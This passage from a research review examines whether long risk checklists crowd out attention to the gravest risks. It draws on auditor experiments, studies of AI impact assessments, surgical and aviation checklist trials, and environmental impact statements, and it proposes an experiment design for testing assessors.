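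In the second experiment, 110 people, mostly practising auditors, did the same task with facts that were more clearly irrelevant. The average estimate changed by only about one percentage point with either format, so there was hardly any dilution to reduce. Together, the results suggest that obviously irrelevant material does little harm and that reassuring material is the bigger danger. In an impact assessment, the reassuring material could be many pages on minor harms the company has handled well, next to a passage on a weak safeguard against a catastrophe.

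Labelling the irrelevant parts may be difficult. To choose the facts for their first experiment, Eilifsen and colleagues showed 41 of them to seven experienced managers from major accounting firms. The managers unanimously judged only five of these facts to be signs of fraud. If specialists disagree this much about fraud, the people who write an AI assessment may not agree on which sections are irrelevant.

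Less extreme judgments can also be more accurate. In a version of the case without the three warning signs, the correct probability of fraud was about 8%. The first estimates of participants who used probabilities were 54 points away from that figure on average, so most must have been far above it. The warning signs justify a higher estimate, but perhaps not one that high, and some participants may have moved closer to the truth when they read the irrelevant good news. The gravest AI risks usually have no known rate to compare with, so it would be hard to tell whether dilution was making readers too calm or correcting an overreaction.

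A few extra lines in a case study are also very different from hundreds of extra pages. Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) used a more realistic task in *Impact Assessment Card*. Their 235 participants included AI developers, compliance experts and members of the American public. Each read about a proposed AI system, either in a full impact assessment report or on a short card, and wrote an email supporting or opposing it. In all three groups, those with the card finished faster and wrote better emails.

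This supports the view that readers get less out of long assessments. But the card also had plainer language and a clearer layout, so its length may not be why it helped. And someone can write a good email without having identified the worst risk. The researchers mention an earlier study of documents describing AI models, in which people without expertise found longer versions harder to understand. One drawback of the shorter version was that people trusted the AI slightly less after reading it.

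### Students filling in AI impact assessments

In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, Johnson and Heidari (2023) had 38 university students fill in one of three real forms: Canada's questionnaire, a form from a US federal council of chief information officers, or Microsoft's template. The students worked in teams of three or four during an 80-minute online class, each playing a machine learning scientist, a product manager or a representative of the users. Half the teams assessed an imaginary video chatbot for general use, and the others assessed a version for first interviews with job applicants.

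Before and after the exercise, each student named the three most important issues and chose the most urgent of seven values, such as safety, privacy and fairness. Half chose a different value the second time. Their average concern about such AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 on a five-point scale.

The new issues often matched the questions on the form. Five students who used Microsoft's template added stereotyping to their top three, and nobody who used another form did. Several students who used the American form, the only one with a question about people under 18, became concerned about children. This fits the evidence from fault trees that people tend to overlook what a list leaves out. It also shows that the people who write a form have a lot of power over what assessors consider important.

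The same data could offer some evidence on crowding out. Each student could name only three issues, so someone who had already named three could add stereotyping only by dropping another. The form helped if the dropped issue was minor but did harm if it was the worst danger. The published results mostly cover what the students added, and the researchers didn't score the severity of any issue.

The exercise also lacked a group that discussed the product for 80 minutes without a form, so the discussion itself may have caused some of the changes. The researchers ran no significance tests and describe their numbers as suggestive.

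A shorter form might not solve the problems the students complained about. Some thought their form left out important harms, and others found questions that didn't apply to their product. One said the quality of an assessment depended on the reliability and creativity of whoever filled it in. Several said the forms didn't suit a general-purpose system, whose dangers depend on what customers later do with it. That is a serious weakness if the forms are used on the most capable AI models, which are mostly general-purpose.

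### Vivid stories and a long template

Many practitioners may give an assessment little thought whatever its length. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025; "RAI" means "responsible AI"), Nahar, Yang and colleagues observed meetings and interviewed staff at a technology organisation that had written templates and procedures for assessing AI harms. The data scientists largely ignored them. One skipped the sections on fairness, another said she would use the templates only if she had to, and one team filled them in afterwards to show clients that it had complied.

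The researchers then tried to interest such people by having a language model write short stories about how a practitioner's own system could cause harm. They designed one set, called "sticky stories", to be concrete, severe and surprising. In one, maintenance software learns that hardly anyone uses a building's accessible lift and keeps postponing its repairs, until the lift breaks down and traps a disabled employee for hours. For the other set, they simply asked the model for examples of harm.

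Twenty-nine practitioners looked for harms from their own projects. Each filled in one section of Microsoft's template without stories, then another section with two stories from one of two sets.

| Average per person | Plain stories | Sticky stories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minutes without stories, then with them | 7.5, then 8.3 | 5.4, then 16.6 |
| Harms listed without stories, then with them | 1.5, then 1.3 | 1.3, then 2.3 |
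| New categories of harm in the second task | 0.3 | 1.4 |

People who read the sticky stories spent three times as long on the second task as on the first, although the form hadn't become longer. By contrast, one of the practitioners with plain stories asked if they could just copy and paste one into the form. The hours available for an assessment can therefore depend partly on whether the assessor thinks the work is worthwhile, whereas the simple model of crowding out assumes they are fixed.

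Participants spent some of the extra time reading the stories and talking about them, because the researchers had asked everyone to think aloud. They could also ask for more stories, and one participant spent 31 minutes on five. Everyone did the task without stories first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the second task, although it should have done so in both groups.

The researchers measured the severity of the stories, but not of the harms people listed. People may therefore have listed more kinds of harm without getting any closer to the worst one. A dramatic story could even distract them from the worst harm if that harm was mundane. About 89% of the sticky stories were relevant to the system, compared with 98% of the plain ones.

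Deng, Barocas and Vaughan (2024), in *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers...*, tested a template for researchers at companies, developed with 25 such researchers and 16 other experts. Its 16 questions cover matters such as who might be affected and how people could misuse the work. Users also judge how likely and how large each harm is and mark it as high or low priority, so the template is partly a tiered assessment.

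Fifteen research interns at a large technology company used the template for a week. They spent between 25 and 150 minutes on it, with an average of 81. Most agreed that it helped them identify negative effects of their work. One intern had assumed that a tool for blind people could do no harm, but changed their mind while filling in the template.

All 15 said they would recommend the template to others, but eight weren't prepared to say they would use it again. One of the main reasons was its length, and one intern called it too long to fill in voluntarily on top of other work. This is some evidence of checklist fatigue, though the interns described reluctance to start another assessment, and the researchers didn't test whether their answers got worse towards the end. The study had no comparison group with a shorter template, and the ratings came from the interns themselves.

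### Who measured severity

An assessor who lists ten small harms may look more thorough than one who finds a single catastrophic harm. Only Tuma and colleagues graded the severity of what people found.

| Experiment | Main measure of success | Severity of what people found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Braz and colleagues | Whether developers found two planted flaws | Not graded, but the flaws were the same for everyone |
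| Tuma and colleagues | Number of realistic threats, and how early the teams found the important ones | Graded as high, medium or low priority |
| Johnson and Heidari | Changes in students' concerns | Not graded, but students chose the value they thought most urgent |
| Nahar and colleagues | Time, and the number and variety of harms | Not graded |
| Deng and colleagues | Time and users' opinions | Not graded, but users set their own priorities |

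In the vehicle study, the exhaustive team wrote down twice as many threats as the other team but half as many high-priority ones. The studies of AI developers would not have detected such a reversal. Even high-priority threats in vehicle security are far less severe than a catastrophe, and none of these experiments involved a harm on the scale of a pandemic.

### What remains untested

None of these researchers reported how long assessors spent on each item, so we don't know whether people spread their effort evenly. The boilerplate in the vehicle study came from an exhaustive method, but nobody has tested whether the same people write more stock text as a form gets longer. The programming experiment, which used two checklists of modest length, found no clear evidence that other items make the analysis of the gravest risk worse. The vehicle study found a large effect, but it had only two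 teams. Evidence from the auditors and the impact assessment card gives somewhat better support to the claim that readers miss the worst risk, but only the experiments with auditors kept the relevant evidence the same while adding other material.

Comparing a checklist with no checklist can't show whether exhaustive lists crowd out attention to the gravest risks. If auditors do badly with a list, the reason could be its length, its content or the mere fact of having one. For example, Asare and Wright (2004) compared a standard risk checklist with none on a real fraud case, and Pincus (1989) studied a red-flag questionnaire.

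### The missing experiment

The following design would test crowding out directly. Its numbers are suggestions that a pilot study should adjust.

**Materials.** The experiment would use a 60-page file about an imaginary company that is about to release a general-purpose AI model. The gravest risk is that someone uses the model to make a pathogen, and the main safeguard is a filter that blocks dangerous requests. The safeguard should have two planted flaws. One should be quick to spot, such as a table showing that the company tested the filter on an earlier model. The other should take work to find. For example, page 12 could contain a claim that the filter checks every typed request, and page 47 a note that files uploaded overnight go straight to the model. Finding these flaws requires no biology, so software security reviewers could find both. The experiment should also use at least two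 more files on different systems, each with its own grave risk and flaws, so that the result doesn't depend on one story.

Researchers would write 40 items for the lists, including the grave one, and have an independent panel rank them by severity beforehand. They would word the grave item identically on every list that includes it and vary its position at random. They would draw the other items on the short lists at random from the remaining 39, because otherwise the result might depend on which three risks accompanied the grave one.

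**Groups.** Recruit people who review systems for a living and assign them at random to one of seven groups.

| Group | What they get | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No list | An instruction to find the most serious ways the system could cause harm | 4 hours |
| Short | 4 items, including the grave one | 4 hours |
| Short with an omission | 4 items without the grave one, and a line for "other risks" | 4 hours |
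| Long and flat | 40 items, including the grave one, with equal depth required | 4 hours |
| Long and tiered | The same 40 items, with a line on each and then two in depth | 4 hours |
| Short, open time | Same as "short" | Up to 12 paid hours |
| Long and flat, open time | Same as "long and flat" | Up to 12 paid hours |

If participants divided four hours equally among the items on their checklist, those with the short list would spend an hour on the grave risk, while those with the long, flat list would spend six minutes on it.

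The main outcome is whether an assessor finds the slow flaw and explains why it matters. Researchers should collect everything each assessor wrote about the grave risk, wherever it appears, and remove any sign of which list the assessor had. Two graders should then score this text separately using an answer key. They should also record whether the assessor found the quick flaw and give the analysis an overall mark.

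Software should log the minutes spent on each item, which would show whether participants divide their time evenly or follow the panel's ranking. Participants should also get a folder of old assessments of other systems, with permission to copy from it. A program can then measure how much text they copy into the minor items and how much into the grave one.

If 60% of assessors with the short list find the slow flaw, each group needs about 170 people to give the experiment an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 45% with the long list. Detecting a fall to 35% would take about 60 per group. All seven groups at the larger size would need 1,190 people, which would be expensive. A cheaper version could start with only the short list and the long, flat list, at four hours per person. That would take 340 people and 1,360 hours of work, or $136,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. Assessors who give up halfway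 should be counted as not having found the flaw, because excluding them could make a tedious list look more effective than it is.

If the long, flat group does worse than the short one with a four-hour limit but equally well with open time, the problem is the time limit. If it still does worse with open time, the long list is probably encouraging shallow answers, as may have happened to the exhaustive team in the vehicle study. If both groups find the quick flaw equally often and differ only on the slow one, that would support the theory's prediction about which hazards are neglected most. If people with no list do as well as those with the short one, the benefit comes from the plain instruction, as it seemed to for the programmers.

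The group with the omission makes it possible to weigh crowding out against the opposite worry. Let S be the share of assessors who find the slow flaw with the short list, L the share with the long, flat list, and O the share with the short list that omits the grave risk. If the authors of short lists leave out the grave risk with probability q, assessors with a short list will find the flaw with probability (1 − q)S + qO. This equals L when

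q = (S − L) / (S − O)

Suppose the results were 60% for S, 45% for L and 10% for O. Then q would be 0.15/0.50, or 0.30. Short lists would be better than long, flat ones only if they omitted the gravest risk less than 30% of the time. The simple model, which in effect set O to zero, gave 0.84.

A follow-up could test decision-makers by giving them all the same well-written passage on the grave risk, placed among either 3 or 39 other sections. Given the auditors' results, those other sections should make the company look good for half the readers and be neutral for the rest. If only the reassuring sections distract readers from the grave risk, removing self-praise from an assessment would matter more than shortening it.

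A single paid session can't reproduce the boredom of a twentieth assessment or the incentive of an employee whose bonus depends on the product's release. The experimenters could have some participants assess a new system every month for a year, and pay others a bonus if the company approves the release. If the gap between the short and the long list grew under either condition, the four-hour version would have underestimated crowding out in real organisations.

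## Field trials and observation of checklists in surgery and aviation

Researchers can watch staff at hospitals and airlines go through the same checklist hundreds of times while doing their real jobs, which isn't possible in a four-hour experiment. In surgery, they have also counted the deaths and complications that followed.

### Short lists and surgical deaths

The World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist has 19 items, which include confirming the patient's identity, preparing for heavy blood loss and counting the sponges. The surgical team goes through them aloud in three stages, before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared 3,733 patients at eight hospitals around the world before the hospitals adopted the checklist with 3,955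 patients afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

The checklist seems to have worked partly by reminding people of things they already knew how to do. The share of patients who received all six basic safety measures the researchers tracked rose from 34% to 57%. But the study had no comparison group, and the researchers had also told each hospital where its safety was deficient, which could have led to some improvement even without the checklist.

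Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues report a Norwegian trial in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*. Five surgical specialties at two hospitals adopted a 20-item version of the checklist one after another, in random order, so the specialties still waiting served as a comparison. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, though that drop could be due to chance.

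The 11.5% covers only the 2,263 operations in which the team used all three parts of the checklist. A later review by the researchers, *Impact of the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist on Patient Safety*, gives a rate of 12.4% for all 3,083 operations after the checklist was introduced. These numbers imply a complication rate of about 15% when the team skipped some or all of the checklist, still well below 19.9%. Either partial use helps or something else had improved. The mix of operations had changed, with orthopaedic surgery rising from 33% to 55% of the total. The benefit remained after the researchers adjusted for specialty and patients' health, but that analysis left out the operations with an incomplete checklist.

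In Ontario, the health ministry made hospitals publish their checklist use from July 2010. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before adoption with the three months after at 101 hospitals, covering more than 215,000 procedures. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was significant. The data are compatible with a fall of up to 20% in the odds of death, but not with the near-halving in the eight-hospital study. About three-fifths of the operations were day surgery, where deaths are rare, but deaths didn't fall significantly among emergency patients or inpatients either.

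### Why the results differ

Urbach and colleagues suggest that Ontario's staff may not have really used the checklist, since the province didn't require team training. They also suggest that earlier studies may have exaggerated the benefit. People often work better when they know researchers are watching, and journals are more likely to publish a success than a failure.

Critics of the Ontario study say that three months was too short, that most hospitals hadn't adapted the checklist to their own work, and that the hospitals reported their own figures for its use (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025, *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*). Those figures never fell below 98% after June 2010. Lucian Leape of Harvard, who wrote the editorial published with the study, also doubted them, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*.

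Staff at a Dutch hospital fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations, and deaths fell only among patients in those operations. This seems to support the critics, but Urbach and colleagues think selection explains much of the pattern. A team trying to save a bleeding patient has less time to fill in a form, so the sickest patients end up in the group with incomplete checklists. The same could be true of the 11.5% in Norway.

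None of these explanations concerns the length of the list, and a much longer one has also done well. De Vries and colleagues (2010) tested SURPASS, a set of checklists that follows the patient from admission to discharge, at six Dutch hospitals. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, the same drop as in the eight-hospital study, but did not improve at five comparison hospitals. However, SURPASS divides its items among ward doctors, nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists, so each person has only a short list. An organisation could do something similar by giving each section of a long impact assessment to a different specialist, provided it also gave them time to complete it.

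### Ticked boxes and finished tasks

Direct observation suggests that the critics were right to distrust hospitals' own figures. Sparks and colleagues studied 671 operations and found that staff completed the checklist 85% of the time, but it was accurate only 54% of the time (Wangoo, Ray and Ho, 2016, *Compliance and Surgical Team Perceptions of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*). Pickering and colleagues watched 294 operations at five British hospitals. The hospitals' audits recorded checklist use in 95% of cases, but teams communicated all the required information in only 55% (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015, *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*).

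Møller and colleagues compared checklist records with videos of the same 45 gynaecological operations in Copenhagen, where a nurse ticks off a local 28-item version on a computer. The records showed that teams completed 89% of the items, but the videos showed that they completed 47%. A similar study in Toronto, *Characterizing and Contextualizing the Use of the Surgical Safety Checklist* (Evangelista, Li and colleagues, 2022), found that teams completed an average of 8 out of 29 items.

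Some of the gap comes from strict scoring. The Danish researchers scored an item as done only if someone said it aloud at the right time. Staff had checked the anaesthesia machine and the patient's oxygen monitor but almost never said so. Staff also counted the sponges and instruments aloud in every operation, but often more than ten minutes before closing the wound, which was too early to be scored as done. So the teams did more of the work than the 47% figure reflects, although colleagues can't correct a mistake in a check they don't hear.

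Staff sometimes fill in the surgical checklist partly by guesswork. *A qualitative study comparing experiences of the surgical safety checklist in hospitals* describes one hospital where a nurse ticked boxes based on what he or she thought had happened, or quietly asked individual colleagues whether they had remembered a task.

### Whether staff skip the grave items

Two of the studies give figures for individual items. The Danish figures for identity, procedure and site come from the pause just before the first cut.

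| Item | Denmark, 45 operations on video | Colorado, 854 operations observed in person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patient's identity | 100% | 95–99% |
| Procedure | 100% | 95–99% |
| Site of the operation | 76% | 91% |
| Anaesthetist's concerns | 22% | 39% |
| Team introductions | 7% | 30% |
| Expected blood loss | 4% | 19% |
| Essential images on display | 2% | 36% |

Surgical teams nearly always check that they have the right patient, an error that would be disastrous to miss. But they rarely discuss heavy bleeding, which can also kill, and they usually skip introductions, which sound trivial by comparison. So the gravity of an item doesn't seem to explain whether staff check it or neglect it. A proper test would rank the items by how many deaths each could prevent, and neither research team did this.

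One possible explanation is that staff prefer questions with a definite answer to those that require a conversation. A report for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ, 2024) found that teams completed discrete procedural prompts more often than other items. If the same were true of impact assessments, "Did you test the filter?" would get better answers than "How might someone get round it?" But the Danish data don't show this pattern. Møller and colleagues sorted items into procedural checks and communication prompts, and their counts give 45% for the checks and 43% for the prompts.

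Relevance may better explain why staff skip items. Biffl and colleagues point out that blood loss may not seem worth discussing before a short, routine operation such as a hernia repair, and that people who work together every day don't need to introduce themselves. If that is why staff skip these items, they are in effect scoping the list informally. The Danish teams did complete more of the list in longer operations, by about three percentage points for each extra hour.

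Nobody writes down the decision to skip an item. According to the Danish records, the team considered the risk of heavy blood loss in 69% of operations, but on video it came up in 4%. Someone reading the records couldn't tell a sensible omission from a careless one. A tiered assessment avoids this problem if the assessor must give a reason for each item dropped.

None of this shows that the other items caused the neglect of blood loss. To find out, researchers would have to remove some of those items and see whether teams then talked about bleeding more often. Neither study established that skipping items harmed patients. Biffl and colleagues didn't collect outcomes, and only eight of the Danish patients went back to hospital within 30 days, too few to support much of a conclusion.

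### How well researchers have documented checklist fatigue

Patient Safety Solutions' *The Great Checklist Debate* (2015) describes that year's debate over the Norwegian trial, which touched on checklist fatigue, the suspected cause of boilerplate in long forms. Two commentators, Stock and Sundt, argued that hospitals should use checklists sparingly, because forgetting a step causes only a small percentage of serious surgical incidents. They proposed that a new checklist should cover a routine sequence in which people easily forget a step, be quick and simple to follow, and help the whole team communicate. These criteria are sensible, but Stock and Sundt were giving their opinion and did not report a test of fatigue.

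There is plenty of evidence that surgical teams are inattentive during checklists. The Colorado observers reported that most of the team was inattentive in 9% of operations and "just going through the motions" in another 4%. In Toronto, the obstacles to using the checklist included items that repeated existing work and items that didn't apply to the operation. These findings don't demonstrate fatigue, because a team that is inattentive today may always have been. Researchers would need to show that attention falls as the burden grows.

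The study by Sparks and colleagues comes closer to testing whether heavier checklist use wears people out. Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Study: 50% Accuracy in Surgical Safety Checklists* that use of the checklist rose from 33% to 94% of operations over a year. If heavier use wore people out, completion and accuracy should have fallen, but both stayed about the same. The study covered only one hospital over one year, and accuracy was already so low that it may not have had far to fall.

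The Danish figures allow a rough check on whether length affects completion, because the three parts of the checklist have different numbers of items. Teams completed 40% of the 15 items before anaesthesia, 47% of the eight before the first cut, and 57% of the five at the end. The last figure excludes nine operations in which the team skipped that part altogether. Counting those as zero lowers it to about 45%, and the apparent effect of fatigue largely disappears. The parts also differ in content and in who is in the room, so even a clear trend would have been hard to interpret.

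One American hospital, Vanderbilt University Medical Center, deliberately varies the length of its surgical checklist. It projects 13 questions on a large screen before the first cut but uses only three in emergencies, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week*. Staff can't continue documenting the case until they have ticked every item, so the compliance rate of essentially 100% doesn't show how carefully they answered. Comparing the two versions wouldn't isolate the effect of length either, because emergencies themselves change how people behave.

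### Repeated computer alerts

Research on computer alerts offers better evidence that quantity matters. When a doctor opens a patient's record, the software may show reminders about overdue tests or warnings about drugs. Alert fatigue is the tendency to dismiss such messages as they pile up. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (Ancker et al., 2017) examined the records of 112 primary care clinicians. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder in the same visit, and 10% less likely for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats.

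Suppose that the 30% drop compounds and that clinicians treat all reminders alike. With three reminders, each is about half as likely to be accepted as a single one would be, so the clinician accepts about 1.5 times as many in total. The total starts to fall with a fourth reminder, but the chance that the clinician accepts the most important one falls as soon as a second is added. A hospital that measured only the total would therefore add too many reminders and make clinicians less likely to accept the most important one.

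The study was observational, and clinicians may not treat all reminders alike. Patients with many reminders tend to be sicker, and a doctor may have good reasons to put off a very sick patient's routine test. Ancker and colleagues also found no sign that clinicians became less responsive to a newly introduced alert over time, and no effect of workload itself. This points more to people learning to ignore messages they have already seen and judged useless than to fatigue.

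If impact assessments work the same way, the risk is greatest for someone who assesses one product after another and keeps giving the same harmless answer to the same questions. Removing those questions, or filling in the old answers for the assessor to check quickly, might help more than shortening the whole form. But reusing answers also produces boilerplate, and the assessor may not notice when an old answer is no longer true.

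### Why pilots' checklists start with the items that kill

Designers of aviation checklists worry more about interruption than about boredom. In *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists*, a 1990 study for NASA, Degani and Wiener advised putting the most critical items as close to the beginning as possible, so that the crew would probably complete them before being interrupted. For some emergencies, pilots also memorise the first few actions and carry them out before opening the manual.

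Simple arithmetic supports this advice. Suppose each item carries a 3% chance that the crew has to stop there for good. They always reach the first item, but they reach the fortieth only about 30% of the time. On a list of four, they reach the last item 91% of the time. Making a list longer therefore raises the risk that the crew never reaches the last item, but doesn't affect whether they reach the first. The same reasoning applies if they stop because of a deadline or because an assessor gives up.

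Two accidents show what can happen when the order or the length of a checklist doesn't suit the emergency.

On 2 September 1998, the pilots of Swissair 111, an MD-11 flying from New York to Geneva, smelled something odd in the cockpit. They turned towards Halifax and began preparing to land. About 13 minutes after the first smell, they cut power to the cabin, the first action on the checklist for smoke of unknown origin. Within a minute, aircraft systems began to fail. The plane hit the sea about 21 minutes after the first smell, killing all 229 people on board.

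In its 2003 report, the Transportation Safety Board of Canada estimated that the full checklist could take 20 to 30 minutes. The crew would have had to switch off groups of electrical systems one at a time and wait to see whether the smoke cleared. The Board criticised the checklist for putting landing preparations at the end, because this played down how quickly smoke from an unknown source can become an uncontrollable fire.

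The Board's analysis suggests that the order of the checklist did not cause these deaths. It calculated that, even from the first smell, the crew did not have enough time to land at Halifax before the fire made a safe landing impossible. The pilots had also started to divert without waiting for the checklist instruction to do so. A better order probably wouldn't have saved this crew, though it might save one facing a slower fire.

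The Board recommended that crews prepare to land without delay when they find smoke from an unknown source, and that regulators make sure crews can finish the smoke checklists quickly enough to stop a fire from taking hold. In 2005, the Flight Safety Foundation published an industry template for smoke and fire checklists. Its first line is a reminder that the crew may need to divert.

On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549, an Airbus A320, hit a flock of geese at about 2,800 feet, shortly after leaving LaGuardia airport in New York, and lost almost all thrust in both engines. The captain landed on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes later, and all 155 people on board survived.

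The first officer used the three-page checklist for the failure of both engines. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's 2010 report, Airbus had designed it for a failure at cruising altitude, where a crew has time to try restarting the engines. The pilots got through about a third of it and never reached the part on landing in water, which included pressing a button that closes valves and other openings on the underside of the plane. Not pressing the button probably made little difference, because the landing tore much bigger holes in the fuselage.

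The captain had also departed from the checklist's order by switching on the auxiliary power unit, a small generator in the tail, before the first officer started the checklist. This was one of the most useful actions of the flight, because it kept the plane's electrical systems working and its flight controls in their normal mode. The Safety Board recommended that the Federal Aviation Administration require manufacturers to write a separate checklist for losing both engines at low altitude.

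In impact-assessment terms, Airbus had covered the right risk category, the loss of both engines, but had written the checklist for a different pathway. Moving the landing items to the top might have hurt a crew at 30,000 feet, who should try to restart the engines first. The best order depends on how much time people have, so a single list can't suit every case.

### How far this carries over to impact assessments

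A surgical checklist prompts known actions, such as giving an antibiotic, and takes little time. The Danish checklist has 28 items, and the median times for its three parts add up to about three minutes. An impact assessment can take weeks, and many of its questions have no known answer. An assessor who reads "biological weapons" still has nearly all the work ahead. The evidence that short checklists save lives therefore only weakly supports short assessments. The trials compared a short list with no list, and they measured the value of a reminder, not the quality of an analysis.

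By Stock and Sundt's criteria, a checklist suits a few important questions in an assessment. Did the company test the version it plans to release? Did someone outside the product team read the results? Who has the authority to stop the release, and does that person know about the worst finding? A short checklist could cover these just before the decision. Working out how an AI system could contribute to a catastrophe doesn't meet the criteria, because it isn't a routine sequence, quick or simple. That open-ended study could stay in a separate document.

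The gap between records and behaviour probably carries over better to AI assessments. The Danish nurses overstated their use of a simple list even though cameras were recording. An assessor who writes "we considered misuse" makes a claim that is much harder to check, often with nobody watching. Regulators who count completed forms could, like Ontario, record nearly perfect compliance while knowing little about what people did.

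Putting the gravest items first would take little effort and should most help readers, who may stop early, and assessors who are short of time. Assessors with weeks to spare can return to any item, so how they divide their time matters more than the order. But someone still has to know which items are the gravest. Aviation designers can learn this from wreckage and flight recorders, yet before 1998 they still put preparing to land at the bottom of the smoke checklist. People who assess catastrophic AI risks have no comparable record of past disasters, so they have to rank many items by judgement alone.

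## Studies of environmental impact statements

Environmental impact statements resemble AI assessments more closely than surgical checklists do. Specialists spend months or years writing them, and most of the harms they describe haven't happened yet. The United States also tried two rules that bear directly on the objection to long checklists. One required agencies to discuss impacts in proportion to their significance, and the other required them to describe the worst case when they lacked important information.

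### How agencies write a statement

NEPA requires a "detailed statement" on any major federal action that would significantly affect the environment. The statement must cover the expected impact, any unavoidable harm, the alternatives, the trade-off between short-term use and long-term productivity, and any irreversible commitment of resources. The agency settles the scope, publishes a draft, collects comments from other agencies and the public, and responds to them in a final statement before making its decision.

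The Supreme Court's *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989) describes an impact statement that the US Forest Service released in 1984 on a proposed ski resort in Washington State. The statement had almost 150 pages of text and 12 appendices, and compared how five levels of development would affect water, soil, air, traffic, the ski market and 75 species of wildlife. In a comment on the draft, the state's game department warned that the resort could cut the state's largest migratory deer herd by more than half. The Forest Service estimated a 15% reduction. It summarised the state's view in the final statement and approved the resort. Public comments make impact statements longer, but in this case they also supplied the gravest warning.

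Complaints about the length of environmental impact statements are almost as old as NEPA. In 1977, President Carter ordered the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees NEPA, to write binding rules that would reduce "the accumulation of extraneous background data" (Council on Environmental Quality, 1986). The rules followed in 1978 and for decades required a tiered assessment. Under the version in the Code of Federal Regulations' *40 CFR 1502.2* (2020), statements "shall not be encyclopedic" and must "discuss impacts in proportion to their significance", with only enough discussion of lesser issues to show why they didn't need more study.

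### Page counts and the recommended limits

The rules also recommended that the text of a final statement normally be under 150 pages, or under 300 for a project of unusual scope or complexity. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Length of Environmental Impact Statements (2013-2018)* (2020) compares 656 final statements with these limits.

| Final statements, without appendices | Average length | 150 pages or fewer | 300 pages or fewer |
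| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2013–2018, whole document | 661 pages | 7% | 27% |
| 2018 only, counting just the text that the limits covered | 489 pages | 19% | 51% |

The second row is the fairer comparison, because the limits didn't apply to summaries, tables of contents or lists of contributors. Even so, about half of the 2018 statements exceeded the higher limit.

A few very long statements raise the average length. Four statements for FirstNet, a communications network for emergency services, averaged 5,654 pages, while the median for all 656 statements was 447. Eighteen statements grew by more than 1,000 pages between draft and final version, often because the agency added the public's comments and its replies.

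The appendices to final statements averaged another 1,042 pages. The Utah oil railway's 3,600 pages consisted of a 637-page statement and 3,000 pages of appendices, according to Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*. The statement itself was slightly shorter than average, and only the appendices were unusually long.

These figures show that agencies routinely ignored the recommended length, but not whether they also ignored the rule on proportion. The Council counted pages without recording what they covered, and a 700-page statement could include 500 pages on its one grave impact.

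### What fills the pages

*Does size matter* examined the length and content of 49 Brazilian impact statements. The statements averaged 2,993 pages, much longer than early Brazilian ones, and their non-technical summaries averaged 94 pages. The most common element was baseline information, which describes the site and its surroundings before the project starts. Carter had complained about this kind of material in his order.

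The finding complicates the objection that long checklists draw attention away from the gravest risks because they list too many harms. An assessor who studied only four harms could still write a thousand pages about the local soil, birds and bus routes. Removing thirty minor harms from a list would remove only the background that went with them. Some of the background is also essential, since the Forest Service couldn't have estimated the loss of deer without knowing how many there were and where they spent the winter.

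Length seemed to depend on a combination of factors, including the project's size, sector and location. The researchers concluded that fixed page limits no longer suited large projects in Brazil. They also called for more research on how length affects decisions, which they hadn't measured.

### How assessors judge that an impact is significant

An assessor can write at length about a severe impact without recognising how severe it is. *Scientific shortcomings in environmental impact statements internationally* (Singh, Lerner and colleagues, 2020) examined 68 statements from British Columbia, California, the Mexican state of Veracruz, Brazil, England and Wales, Queensland and New Zealand. The number of potential impacts varied widely, but assessors everywhere called few of them significant, with a median of two per statement. For cumulative impacts, which combine with those of other projects,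 the median was zero.

That could be a good sign, because the most harmful projects may drop out before anyone finishes a statement. But the researchers also found reasons to distrust the judgements. In 19% of the statements, assessors rated impacts both before and after mitigation (the measures planned to reduce them). They proposed mitigation for 447 significant impacts and then decided that 425 of these would no longer be significant, leaving only 22, or about 5%.

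Many of those decisions may have been correct, since spraying water on a building site does keep the dust down. But the researchers found no statement in which the assessors examined both how well the mitigation would work and how uncertain that was. Some promises were also vague, with phrases such as "where feasible" or "will attempt".

An impact statement can list a grave impact and still analyze it weakly. Acid mine drainage is polluted water that can harm ecosystems for decades or even centuries after a mine closes. The nine statements for mines at risk of it all included plans to prevent or treat it. But most covered no more than four years after the mine's closure, and only one covered as long a period as the scientific evidence would justify.

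A shorter list of harms might not have fixed this, because drainage was already on the list and the assessors chose the wrong time span. They might have chosen better with more hours, but Singh and colleagues didn't test whether longer statements had worse analyses.

The researchers found that assessors relied on professional judgement for most or all of their decisions about significance, and that 69% of the statements didn't clearly explain the criteria. Only three of the 68 statements documented using a model linking causes to effects when choosing which impacts to study. Only 4% explicitly considered whether the impacts of different projects might amplify or offset each other. These weaknesses of method could appear in an assessment of any length.

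### Scoping in practice

If long statements neglect the worst impacts, the obvious remedy is to drop minor impacts early. In Britain, a developer proposes a scope for the assessment, and officials respond with an opinion on what it must cover. The consultancy AECOM reviewed a random sample of 15 statements for government-approved major infrastructure projects. The statements averaged 12 technical chapters and about 850 pages, excluding figures and appendices. The statement for a gas pipeline had eight chapters, and the one for an offshore wind farm had 25.

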